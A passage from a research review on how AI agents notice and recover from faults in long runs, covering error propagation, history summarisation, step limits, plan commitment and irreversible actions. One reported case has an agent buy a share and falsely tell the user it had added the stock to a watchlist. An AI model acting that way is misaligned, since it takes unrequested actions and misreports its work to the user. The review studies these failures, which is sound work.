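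A calculation supports this. If a model had a constant 57.2% chance of getting each step right, regardless of earlier mistakes, and received no credit after its first mistake, its average accuracy over six steps would be 21%, close to the measured 17.9%.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same calls, counting a call as correct if it was right for the number the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier error lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 15% and that of another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, by 32%. The 89% intervals are wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%), but both exclude zero. So errors in the history make these models perform worse, though by much less than the 68%. The rest of the loss is propagation, and making the model better at ignoring old errors would not prevent it, because the value it works from would still be wrong.

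Most of the larger models made too few mistakes to show how they would respond to one. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps with its own history.

### Losing track of a count

A model may handle each new input well but still make mistakes in a value that it has to carry from step to step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 records, one at a time, with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the code and the sum. Serval scored these parts separately.

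Without added text, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the counter went wrong in every run, and 63% of its values were incorrect. The error rate for the codes and sums was 0.58% with the block and 0.77% without it. Repeating the test on a second machine gave the same contrast, although the results there don't rule out a moderate increase in errors on codes and sums.

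Prompt length is unlikely to explain the damage to the counter. The harness removed each block of text from the history after use, so at step 100 the prompt was only about 14% longer than it would have been without the block. The block's position, between the last counter value and the new record, may have mattered more, but Serval's further tests did not settle this.

Recognising duplicates became harder in the second half of the run even without added text. The model recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as well after step 200 as before it, but it missed 20 of 80 repeats from 150 steps earlier and 8 of 80 from 300 steps earlier. It also reported 39 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with one before. An agent that has to notice a conflict between a new result and an old one could have the same trouble. If so, how far back the old evidence is would matter more than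 when the fault began.

Serval also injected a fault directly by having the harness change one counter value in the model's history to be ten too high at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value, and its count was still ten too high about 20 steps later. When the harness stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

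A single reminder was less reliable. In a further test, irrelevant text caused the counter to go wrong in 15 runs, and the harness gave the correct count only once, at the next step. The model returned to the right count for at least five steps in eight of these runs, but in four of the eight it later went wrong again. Serval lists when each error happened, so early and late errors can be compared at almost the same fault age. Leaving out one error too close to the end to judge, the reminder worked for at least five steps after three of the eight errors before step 100 and five of the six later ones. These cases are far too few to show that late errors are easier to correct, but there is no sign in them that a longer history made correction harder.

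### How far this applies to current agents

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to the best agents of 2026. Much of the evidence comes from small models, or models with reasoning switched off, doing tasks that a current agent would handle with a short program. Stronger models are also misled much less by wrong attempts, at least in mathematics.

A longer history can help some models. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models choose their next action at different stages of a run. The Gemini 2.5 models and most open models did best early and got worse as the history grew, while GPT-5 did best in the middle. A strong model may be able to use the extra tool feedback it has later in a run.

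The tendency to continue from a stored value without checking it does seem to carry over to much stronger agents. Serval's model did this with its counter, and the agents in He and colleagues' customer-service tests did something similar with false return dates.

### What a shorter window hides

If old errors cause new ones, the harness could remove them by shortening the history. A shorter history might also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models on finding the decisive error in a failed run, and they were less accurate on longer runs, which also contained more errors to choose from. A sample of failed runs averaged 7.6 errors per run. Only one error in each run was decisive, and the agents had already repaired 62% of the others.

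However, the harness may remove something the agent still needs. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such losses in runs without a fault. They took tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts, stopped a successful run partway and had one of 12 models summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. The table shows how often the agent finished correctly, averaged over the 12 models.

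| Point at which the summary replaced the history | Web search | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% of the run | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% of the run | 34.6% | 86.1% |

In a search task, almost everything the agent has learned is in its history, so summarizing that history late in the run can lose more information. A programming agent's progress is also saved in the files. Even with no history or summary, the programming agent finished 71.9% of the tasks from the 75% point.

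The agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed, so it had few to spare for searching again for lost evidence. This limit, which was tightest at the 75% point, probably explains part of the losses. The three groups also contained different tasks, although Chen, Chen and colleagues balanced the groups by run length.

The same difference between files and history could help or hinder an agent's recovery from a fault. A wrong edit to a program stays in the files, where a test may reveal it, but a wrong conclusion from a web page may survive only as a line in the summary, without the page that would disprove it. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that summaries sometimes presented a guess as fact, more often when the agent stopped too early than when it ran out of actions. When the summary left out something critical, the agent more often repeated finished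 work.

A harness can lose evidence long before the context window is full. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes this in one harness and mentions another that cuts off every tool result at 24,000 characters. If the line that would expose a fault comes after that point, the agent never receives it. Errors caused by a bad summary, however, can show up quickly. *Slipstream* (2026) found that in web search tasks, 97% of these errors first became visible at the next step and the rest one step later, so a harness that keeps the full history a little longer could still go back to it.

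Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of cleaning up a history in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used natural errors, taking 319 states from runs in which another model had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan. Each state came from two-thirds of the way through a task. They left the wrong value in the grid, changed only the history, and let two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue for up to 24 steps. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that were right at the end, not as completion of the whole task.

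| History the model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original history, with the error | 50.1% |
| Original history plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original history plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Altered history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The altered history contained the right answer but led to worse results than the original history, which contained the error. The model may have treated the square as finished and not returned to it, but that can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss was in other squares. The comparison between the note and the altered history is also imperfect, because the note came from the user and the altered entry appeared to be the agent's own action.

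In a second experiment, the researchers either kept or reversed a change the agent had just made to a database, then showed it a message reporting success or failure. When they had reversed the change, the agent completed 28% of tasks after the false success message, compared with 45% after the true failure message. When they had kept the change, it completed 49% after the true success message, compared with 38% after the false failure message.

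Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote single entries and did not test a sliding window or a full summary, so their results don't show how much harm either would do. The results do show that removing signs of an error without repairing its effects can be risky. The harness could instead keep a short note about each known error, but the note that helped in this experiment contained the correct value, which a harness often won't have. In their separate test, a note that identified the wrong action and value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

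## How many steps are left to repair the fault

Even an agent that still has all the evidence of a fault needs enough steps to act on it. If the harness ends every run at the same step, a later fault leaves the agent fewer steps to notice and repair it. A simple model shows how much this alone can lower recovery from late faults.

### A model with a constant chance of noticing

Suppose the harness ends a run after H steps and a fault enters at step k. At each later step the agent has the same chance r of noticing the fault, and the repair then takes c further steps. (Here c is the length of the repair, not the takeover step, as in the formula of Hu and colleagues.) To finish in time, the agent has to notice the fault by step H − c, which gives it H − k − c chances. It misses the fault on any one of them with probability 1 − r, and on all of them with probability (1 − r)^(H − k − c). The chance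 of recovery is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(H − k − c),

or zero if H − k − c is zero or less. The table uses H = 60 and r = 0.1.

| Onset | Steps left | Recovery if the repair takes 4 steps | Recovery if it takes 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 99% | 98% |
| 30 | 30 | 94% | 86% |
| 45 | 15 | 69% | 34% |
| 55 | 5 | 10% | 0% |

The agent is equally good at noticing and repairing faults in every row. Recovery barely changes with the timing of the fault during the first half of the run, then drops steeply for later faults. With a four-step repair, recovery stays at 90% or more for any fault that enters by step 34.

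Some repairs can realistically take 11 steps. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models resume runs just after a natural error. When the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered successfully in customer-service tasks, it took a median of 11 calls to the model, including those needed to finish the task. The median was 15 when the model was given a repair plan that told it to ask the user before correcting anything.

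### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats a run as finished once the fault is repaired, but the agent usually has other work left. In the travel-budget example, the limit is 70 steps. After a fault at step 10, the agent has 60 steps left but needs 50 of them for the rest of the plan, so it has ten to spare. It also has ten to spare after a fault at step 55. The later fault leaves just as many steps for the repair, but gives the agent fewer chances to notice the mistake before it sends the budget off.

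An early fault can take longer to repair, though. Suppose the agent corrects one wrong item per step and can correct at most ten. The wrong Leeds figure from step 10 has spoiled ten items by step 21 and 18 by step 30, so the agent has to notice it within 11 steps. With r = 0.1, the chance of that is 69%. A fault at step 55 takes one step to fix, which leaves the agent four chances to notice it before sending the budget, and a 34% chance of doing so. The agent is still less likely to recover from the late fault, but the difference is much smaller than in the table.

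The assumption that an agent is equally likely to notice a fault at every step is also doubtful. With r = 0.1, the agent would notice half of all faults within seven steps, and fewer at each step after that. Most of the desktop errors that Hu and colleagues traced stayed hidden until the final step, when it was too late to fix them. An agent is probably more likely to notice a wrong figure when it uses or checks that figure than when it formats a chart.

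Agents also don't always repair the faults they notice. In 95 failed runs of systems with several agents, Wang and colleagues found that the agents detected the problem in a third of the runs but never removed it. Because all of these runs failed, they are weak evidence of how often detection works in general, but they show that r is not the same as the chance of repair.

Some faults can't be repaired, no matter how many steps remain. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs on function-calling tasks state by state. In nine cases they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the erroneous action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run.

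The model can also underestimate recovery, because it assumes the agent cannot reject a fault when it first appears. In Lyu and colleagues' science questions, a late change of units did only modest harm, even though the AI models had few turns left.

### How quickly agents repair their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how long repairs take. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs of agents working in browsers and desktop programs, with 1,403 natural errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. An error counts as repaired if the agent removes it or gets around it without help, even if the agent then fails the task, so repair in this dataset is closer to correction than to recovery.

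In one run, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field at step 3. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognised the problem at step 5 and repaired it by reopening the airline's page at step 8, five steps after the error.

| | OSWorld (mostly desktop tasks) | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Repaired without help | 54.8% | 32.8% |
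| Median steps from error to repair | 2 | 3 |
| Longest repair | 78 | 48 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its OSWorld errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%, but on the tasks they shared, both took a median of two steps to repair an error.

If most repairs take two or three steps, a limit on the number of steps in a run should matter only for errors in the last few steps. For a rough estimate, suppose that 54.8% of errors are repairable and that the agent fixes half of the remaining repairable errors every two steps. It would then repair 45% of all errors with five steps left and just over 54% with 15. Going from 15 steps to 50 would add less than one percentage point. The 45.2% of errors that are not repairable would remain however long the run continued.

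This estimate can't be quite right, because it would make a repair after 78 steps practically impossible. The median is also misleading, because it covers only errors that the agent repaired. If an error occurs five steps before a recording ends, the data can show only a repair within five steps or no repair, so slow repairs are under-represented. If unrepaired errors are included, the agent had repaired half of all OSWorld errors only once about 91% of the eventual repairs were complete, which must have taken well over two steps.

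A fairer calculation would, for each fault age, divide the number of repairs at that age by the number of unrepaired errors in runs that were still going. Duan and colleagues have the data for this, and could also group the errors by the number of steps left. Without this analysis, nobody can tell how many of the unrepaired errors the agents would have fixed with more time.

The short median probably also reflects the kind of error, since a click in the wrong place shows up on the next screen, while a wrong decision can stay hidden for many steps. Repairing small slips quickly doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error in a run, but 18.0% when they repaired only some, about the same as when they repaired none (20.6%).

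### Raising the limit

Changing the step limit tests more directly whether agents run out of steps. Most such experiments don't separate steps spent on repairs from steps spent on ordinary work, so they can show that a limit was too low but not whether faults were the reason.

The limit of 100 steps was plainly too low in *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long web tasks. Doubling it raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%, though 14.5% of runs still reached the 200-step limit. But in the most common remaining failure, the agent collected plenty of information and never wrote the required document. More steps alone may not fix this.

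In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, raising the limit on tool calls from 5 to 10 increased success and sharply reduced the number of runs that hit the limit, but raising it from 10 to 15 made little difference to either.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the step limit from 50 to 300 on difficult web-search questions. The success rate rose with the limit, but the typical successful run got no longer, while the typical failed run used every step it was allowed. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) similarly reports that failed runs of two small models were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones, often because the agent kept repeating itself. So reaching the limit doesn't show whether a run needed a few more steps or had been stuck for a long time.

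Allowing more steps can even go with worse results. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), where agents place objects in a simulated environment, success was 51.5% with a limit of 30 steps and 60.0% with 50, but lower again with 100. The paper attributes the drop to longer runs giving agents more opportunities to make mistakes that build on one another. If the limit doesn't affect how agents behave, their first 50 steps should be the same whether the limit is 50 or 100. A real drop would then mean that some agents spoiled work that would have passed at step 50. Agents do sometimes undo their own repairs. In the function-calling runs where Dokme and colleagues gave the model a repair plan, the model corrected the error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them.

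### More steps and fewer restored states

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest fall in recovery, but its definition of recovery explains at least part of the fall. An agent counts as having recovered only if it restores the computer to its state before the fault, even if it finishes the task by another route.

The researchers began with successful runs on OSWorld, replayed each one three times and kept only those that succeeded every time. They then injected a fault by stopping a replay at a chosen step and telling the same model to take the run off course, usually with a single action. The agent continued from the faulty state with its full history and a small number of steps, but no warning. When the steps ran out or the agent stopped, the harness carried out the rest of the original successful actions. The agent passed if its screen had almost exactly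 matched the one before the fault and those remaining actions completed the task.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |

Success fell steadily for the three general-purpose models. The two models trained specifically to operate computers showed no such trend, and EvoCUA-32B hardly ever passed.

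Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't solve the agents' difficulty with recovery, but the table can't show that extra steps make agents less likely to finish the task. An agent might close a wrongly opened menu at its first step and then get on with the task. After two steps, it may still be close to the earlier state. After ten, it has done more useful work, its screen looks different, and the harness repeats actions that the agent has already carried out. The agent wasn't told to stop once it had restored the earlier state, so the better it continues, the more likely it is to be counted as a failure. Testing whether extra steps make agents less likely to finish would require letting the same agents continue to the end under each limit and checking their results in the usual way.

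Another of their experiments measured task completion. An error detector could interrupt the agent and start a recovery attempt of up to ten steps, in which the same model was explicitly told to restore an earlier state. Allowing more attempts per run helped Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B but hurt EvoCUA-32B, which often ended up further off course. The recovery steps did not count toward the 50 steps allowed for the task. If they had, each failed attempt would also have used up steps the agent needed for the task.

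### Attempts that build on earlier failures

In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) use a very simple setup to show when extra attempts help. They tested short programs with fixed rules rather than language models, so the results illustrate the logic but give no evidence of how often real agents succeed.

Each task has eight operations, and for each one the program has to pick the right option out of four or eight. A wrong choice produces an error message and changes nothing else. The run ends when the program makes more wrong choices than it is allowed. One program guesses at random, another guesses but never repeats a choice that has failed, and a third does the same but also tracks two of the values that determine the right options.

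| Wrong choices allowed | Forgets failed choices | Remembers failed choices | Also tracks two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 44.6% |
| 56 | 78.6% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% follows from arithmetic, because with eight options, a program that remembers its failures can make at most seven wrong choices per operation, or 56 in all. Memory made little difference when the allowance was tiny, since the program had few failures to learn from. With an allowance of eight, having some of the answers helped far more than memory alone.

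The forgetful program behaves like the agent in the formula. With eight options, its chance of success is 1/8 on every try, so it finds the right one within eight tries 66% of the time. For the program that remembers, the chance rises from 1/8 to 1/7, then 1/6 and so on, until success is certain on the eighth try.

A language-model agent can do worse than both an agent that remembers its failed attempts and one that forgets them. Qwen3-8B, for example, nearly always repeated its mistakes in the household tasks of He, Chang and colleagues. A harness that removes failed attempts from the history could make an agent forget them. Real repairs are also harder than this test, since a wrong attempt may produce no error message and may do further damage.

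### Separating onset from the steps left

An experimenter who saw recovery fall as steeply as it does in the formula's table might wrongly attribute the drop to the long history or to the agent's commitment to its plan.

One remedy is to end each run a fixed number of steps after the fault. With 20 steps after each onset and a four-step repair, the formula gives 81% at every onset, so if the depth curve still slopes with onset, the slope needs another explanation. Hu and colleagues took a similar approach to fault age, allowing up to 100 further steps at every takeover. In the robot tests of CALVIN-MAX, equalising the steps removed most of an apparent timing effect.

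Late faults also need a full window for observing recovery. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, looks for recovery within ten decisions of the first error, or fewer if the recording ends sooner. It keeps errors without conclusive evidence of recovery in the total, so an error near the end is less likely to count as recovered.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) measured recovery within a window of only three decisions, and only for runs that first left the correct path within their first ten steps. It compared runs of the same task that left the path at similar points after similar progress. Agents that returned to the path within the window finished the task about 10 percentage points more often than those that didn't (interval 6 to 14). Part of this difference may be because some errors were easier to repair.

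Giving an agent the same number of steps after every fault works well for measuring correction, but it can make recovery from early faults look too hard. In the travel-budget example, an agent with 20 steps after a fault at step 10 could correct the figure but not finish the proposal. To measure recovery, the experimenter could instead allow the steps a fault-free continuation would need, plus a fixed number of spare steps for repairs, wherever the fault occurs. An agent with a late fault would still have fewer steps in which to notice it before finishing.

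An experimenter can get both measures by giving every continuation a generous step limit, without telling the agent the limit, and recording when the agent corrects the fault and when it finishes. They can then work out from the same runs how many would have succeeded under any smaller limit.

The formula also gives a way to test whether poor recovery from late faults is due to a lack of steps. It predicts that giving the agent 40 more steps after the fault at step 55 raises recovery from 10% to 99%. If recovery stays near 10%, a lack of steps was not the cause.

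## Commitment to a plan and actions that cannot be undone

Extra steps help only if the agent changes its plan and the damage can be undone. Suppose the agent in the travel-budget example discovers at step 50 that the Leeds figure is wrong. It might finish the proposal anyway because most of the work is done. Even if it corrects every file, it can't take back the draft it mailed to the office managers at step 45.

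An agent may become more committed to its plan as it puts more work into it. As the run goes on, it may also take more actions that affect things outside its own files and can't be undone. These problems need different remedies, because a better model or a clearer warning might persuade the agent to reconsider its plan but can't unsend an email. To tell the two problems apart, an experimenter has to establish that the fault can still be corrected before testing whether the agent corrects it.

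### Do language models stay with a failing course?

People often keep putting money into a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this in 6,500 trials based on a classic experiment with people.

In the main test, the model played a finance executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the division it had chosen an average of $4.65 million, compared with $14.41 million after good results. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the averages were $5.18 million and $14.19 million. People in the original experiment were most likely to stay with a failing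 division when they had chosen it themselves, whereas the model gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the choice than when a predecessor had.

In a second test, the model advised an executive on the new investment. After bad results, it never supported putting more money into the same division. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of cases, so it rejected nearly every proposal. After good results, it supported switching away from the successful division in 85.8% of cases and staying with it in 5.6%. These answers are too odd to be evidence of good judgement.

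The model stayed with the failing course much more often in two other set-ups. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. They kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. However, the paper's figures for how the pairs divided the money are inconsistent. The average share for one division is 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, the overall average should be about 73%.

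In the other set-up, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The stock options gave the executive a financial reason to support the division, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of past investment.

These decisions resemble agent runs only slightly. The model had no tools or files, made one or two decisions, and was told plainly that results were bad, which an agent with a silent fault is not. Barkett and colleagues also didn't vary when the bad news came, so their results can't show whether commitment grows during a run. There is therefore still no direct test of Zhang and colleagues' explanation of late losses in written reasoning, which is that models become more committed as they go. The main investment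 test does suggest that a model won't automatically stay with a course once it is clearly told that the course is failing.

### Planning everything in advance

A harness can commit an agent to a fixed plan. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, compared two GPT-4o-mini agents on 812 tasks from WebArena, a set of working test websites. One agent chose each action after seeing the current page. The other wrote a complete plan after seeing only the first page, and the harness repeated that plan in every later prompt. All the errors occurred naturally.

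The researchers recorded how a person completed nearly every task. They counted a deviation when the agent left the person's path, and a recovery when it later took one of the person's next actions. By this measure, the step-by-step agent recovered from 36% of its deviations and the planning agent from 31%. An agent that recovers in this sense can still fail the task, and a deviation can be a different route that works just as well.

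In one task, the agent had to find the walking time from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard. It wrote its plan before seeing the page where it needed to switch the map to walking directions, so the plan left out that step. A person looking at that page noticed the setting and changed it.

The five-point difference is weak evidence that plans hinder recovery. Recovery rates varied far more between tasks, with standard deviations of 19 points for the step-by-step agent and 12 for the planning agent. The agents also had to recover from different deviations, since the planning agent completed 58% of the person's steps and the step-by-step agent completed 82%. A fairer test would start both agents from the same wrong page, once early in a task and once late.

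### When to keep a damaged plan

Dropping a plan has drawbacks too, so an agent that keeps a damaged one isn't necessarily making a mistake. Tewari (2026), who works at the AI investment firm Omega Venture Partners, derives a rule for this choice in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. The rule is theoretical, with no data from agent runs.

Suppose something breaks part of the remaining plan, as when an airline cancels a flight. Let x be the share of the remaining actions that the agent now has to recheck. Its three options are worth

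repair the plan: V − q(x) − k(x) − s·m(x)

write a new plan: V − K − s·M

give up: W

V is the value of finishing under the best plan still available, and q(x) is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead. Repairing the plan takes effort k(x) and changes it by m(x), while replanning takes effort K and changes it by M. Each unit of change carries a penalty s, because people or other agents may be relying on the old plan. W is the value of giving up, for example by handing the task to a person.

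Repair becomes less valuable as the damage grows, while the other two options keep the same value. The agent should therefore repair the plan up to some threshold of damage and take the better of the other two options beyond it. If a new plan would change too much of what others rely on, repair may be better than replanning at any level of damage.

For example, suppose V is 100, making a new plan subtracts 20, and repair subtracts 50x for effort and lost quality combined, where x is the damaged fraction of the plan. If changing the plan causes no other loss, repair is worth 100 − 50x and a new plan is worth 80, so the agent should repair when less than 40% of the plan is damaged. If handing the task to a person is worth 85, a new plan is never the best choice, and the agent should hand over the task once the damage passes 30%. If making a new plan subtracts nothing and nobody relies on the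 old one, a new plan is worth 100, which is more than any repair.

The threshold also varies with how the actions depend on each other. In a chain of 20 actions, each relying on the one before, breaking one at random means rechecking 10.5 actions on average, including the broken one. In four separate chains of five, the average is 3. Breaking the second action of the long chain affects 19 actions, while breaking the nineteenth affects two, so damage near the start of the remaining work is more likely to justify a new plan.

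Tewari shows that when plans break repeatedly, an agent can be right to continue with a plan it would never choose if it were starting over, because each change carries a penalty. Repairs also make the plan harder to adapt, and eventually a new one becomes worthwhile. An observer can't tell whether an agent is wrong to persist without knowing these penalties.

Tewari checked the mathematics with about 1.6 million numerical evaluations, but these don't test whether real agents' costs behave as the model assumes. The rule also applies only once the agent knows that the plan is damaged, so it doesn't help with a silent fault until the agent discovers it.

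### Interruptions that make agents drop correct answers

Agents can also abandon a good course too easily. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small critic model to predict, from a run in progress, whether the agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a general warning. The harness could interrupt up to three times per run.

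On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the interruptions never improved the average score. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of questions correctly without interruptions and 50% to 55% with them, depending on the type. GLM-4.7 lost zero to four points. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 38%, and often used up its steps without giving an answer.

Qwen-3-8B was asked for a Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without interruptions, it immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which was counted as wrong. On another question, it replaced the correct year, 1974, with 2004.

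The interruptions spoiled only HotPotQA answers that the agent would otherwise have got right at step 0 or 1, counting from zero. This doesn't show that early interruptions do more harm than late ones within a long run, because most successful runs may have ended that quickly, leaving few longer ones to spoil. When the harness could interrupt only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B scored 53%, compared with 51% in a test where the harness could interrupt at any time and 57% with no interruptions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

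Waiting to warn the agents also removed the benefit in ALFWorld's household tasks, which they usually failed. Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of these tasks without interruptions, up to 8.6% when warnings could come at any step, and 5.8% when they could come only late.

Whether interruptions help therefore depends partly on how often the agent would have failed without them. In a pilot of 50 household tasks, 89% of runs failed without interruptions. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At those rates, they would rescue roughly 11 of every 100 tasks and spoil 6. If the agent would otherwise have succeeded at half the tasks, they would rescue 6 and spoil 28. The warning in these tests contained no information about what was wrong, so the agent had no good way to tell a useful warning from a false alarm.

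### Warnings about real errors

In SecondChance, the benchmark by Dokme and colleagues, every warning is about a real error. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks in simulated customer service, function calling and personal apps. A program flagged actions that left the data in a different state from the task's reference solution, and the researchers screened out doubtful cases. They selected 129 checkpoints, each saved right after a natural error that still needed correcting. For example, an agent might switch on roaming for the wrong phone line, which is a silent error because the tool reports success.

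Twelve models continued from the checkpoints with four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations. At the first level, they received no help. At the second, they received a message that an earlier action was a mistake, and at the third, the message also identified which action. At the fourth, they received a repair plan with a description of the error, a tested way to undo it where one was known, and guidance on when to involve the user.

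| Help | GPT-6.1-sol, error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | All models, error corrected | All models, complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, follow company policy and make no false claims. This standard is stricter than finishing the task correctly. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

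GPT-6.1-sol had the highest rates of complete recovery both with and without a repair plan. It ran only on the 75 customer-service and function-calling checkpoints, so its rates and the averages for all models don't cover exactly the same errors.

Telling most models which action was wrong made almost no difference, so failing to notice the error can't fully explain why they didn't correct it. They may have preferred to continue with the task, or not known how to undo the action. The repair plan could help with either problem, so its success doesn't show which one mattered more. Most continuations also started from another model's run, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model's attachment to its own plan.

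Some behaviour did look like persistence. In customer-service cases with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error to the user in 61% of runs with a repair plan but never corrected it. In 26% of all its runs on these cases, it left the error in place and made another change to the same item, such as switching on roaming for the wrong line again.

A further test suggests that missing knowledge accounts for part of the problem. On 18 function-calling checkpoints, the researchers gave ten models the exact commands to undo the error. This raised the correction rate a further 14.4 percentage points above that with the repair plan. Complete recovery rose by only 3.3 points (interval −1.2 to 8.2) because the models often failed to finish the rest of the task.

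### When repair becomes impossible

Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of the 129 errors could be corrected. They found a working correction for 57, proved from the simulated systems' code that 15 could not be corrected, and could not settle the remaining 57. The models corrected none of the 15 impossible errors and only four of the unsettled ones, so some of the other 53 may also be impossible to correct.

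Irreversible actions don't explain most of the failures on the other errors. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries on the 37 customer-service and function-calling errors with a known correction, and six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%. For 12 of all 57 errors with a known correction, no model recovered at any level of help.

In the 30 function-calling runs mentioned earlier, the error became impossible to repair at the erroneous action itself in nine and stayed fixable to the end in 14. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining seven. To identify the exact action that made repair impossible, they had to show that the correct state was still reachable just before it and prove that it was unreachable just after.

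In one of the nine cases, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it ordered a share instead and told the user that it had added the stock to the list. The simulated broker can cancel an order but can't erase it, and the correct state had no trace of the purchase in the order book. A real user might have been satisfied with a cancelled order, so calling recovery "impossible" here applies a strict standard.

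These results are evidence against a repair window that closes gradually. If each further step had some chance of making repair impossible, some windows should have closed between the error and the end of the run, but this happened in none of the 23 settled cases. In nine, the agent had no time to repair the error. In the other 14, it could have started a repair at any point before the run ended, although later work might have made the repair longer.

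The sample is far too small to rule out that some errors become impossible to fix only later in a run. Only 14 errors were known to be fixable after the action. Even if 19% of such errors later became unfixable, a sample of 14 would include none of them about one time in 20. Some of the seven unsettled cases may also have become unfixable later, and the method makes such cases harder to identify. Just before the error, the data are still correct, so the researchers can show that the correct state is reachable without finding a repair. To establish when an error later became unfixable, they would have to find a repair that still worked at the last possible moment.

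The simulated systems also change only when the agent or user acts. Outside a simulation, a colleague may read an incorrect email or a warehouse may ship a wrong order while the agent is working on something else. In programming runs, Zhao and colleagues marked lock-in at the point where agents' repairs stopped succeeding, which also tended to come soon after the error. Repair may still have been possible after that point.

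A depth curve can be smooth even if the window for full recovery closes at a single step in each run. In the travel-budget example, the agent can completely correct a wrong figure introduced at step 10 until it mails the draft at step 45. In another task, the first action that cannot be undone might come at step 20 or step 60. Because that step varies, recovery averaged over many tasks would fall gradually with fault age.

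### Changes that come after an irreversible action

Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite, as when the agent creates a file that it can later delete.
- Compensable actions have no exact opposite but do have an acceptable remedy. The agent can follow a wrong mail with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
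- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, have no acceptable remedy.

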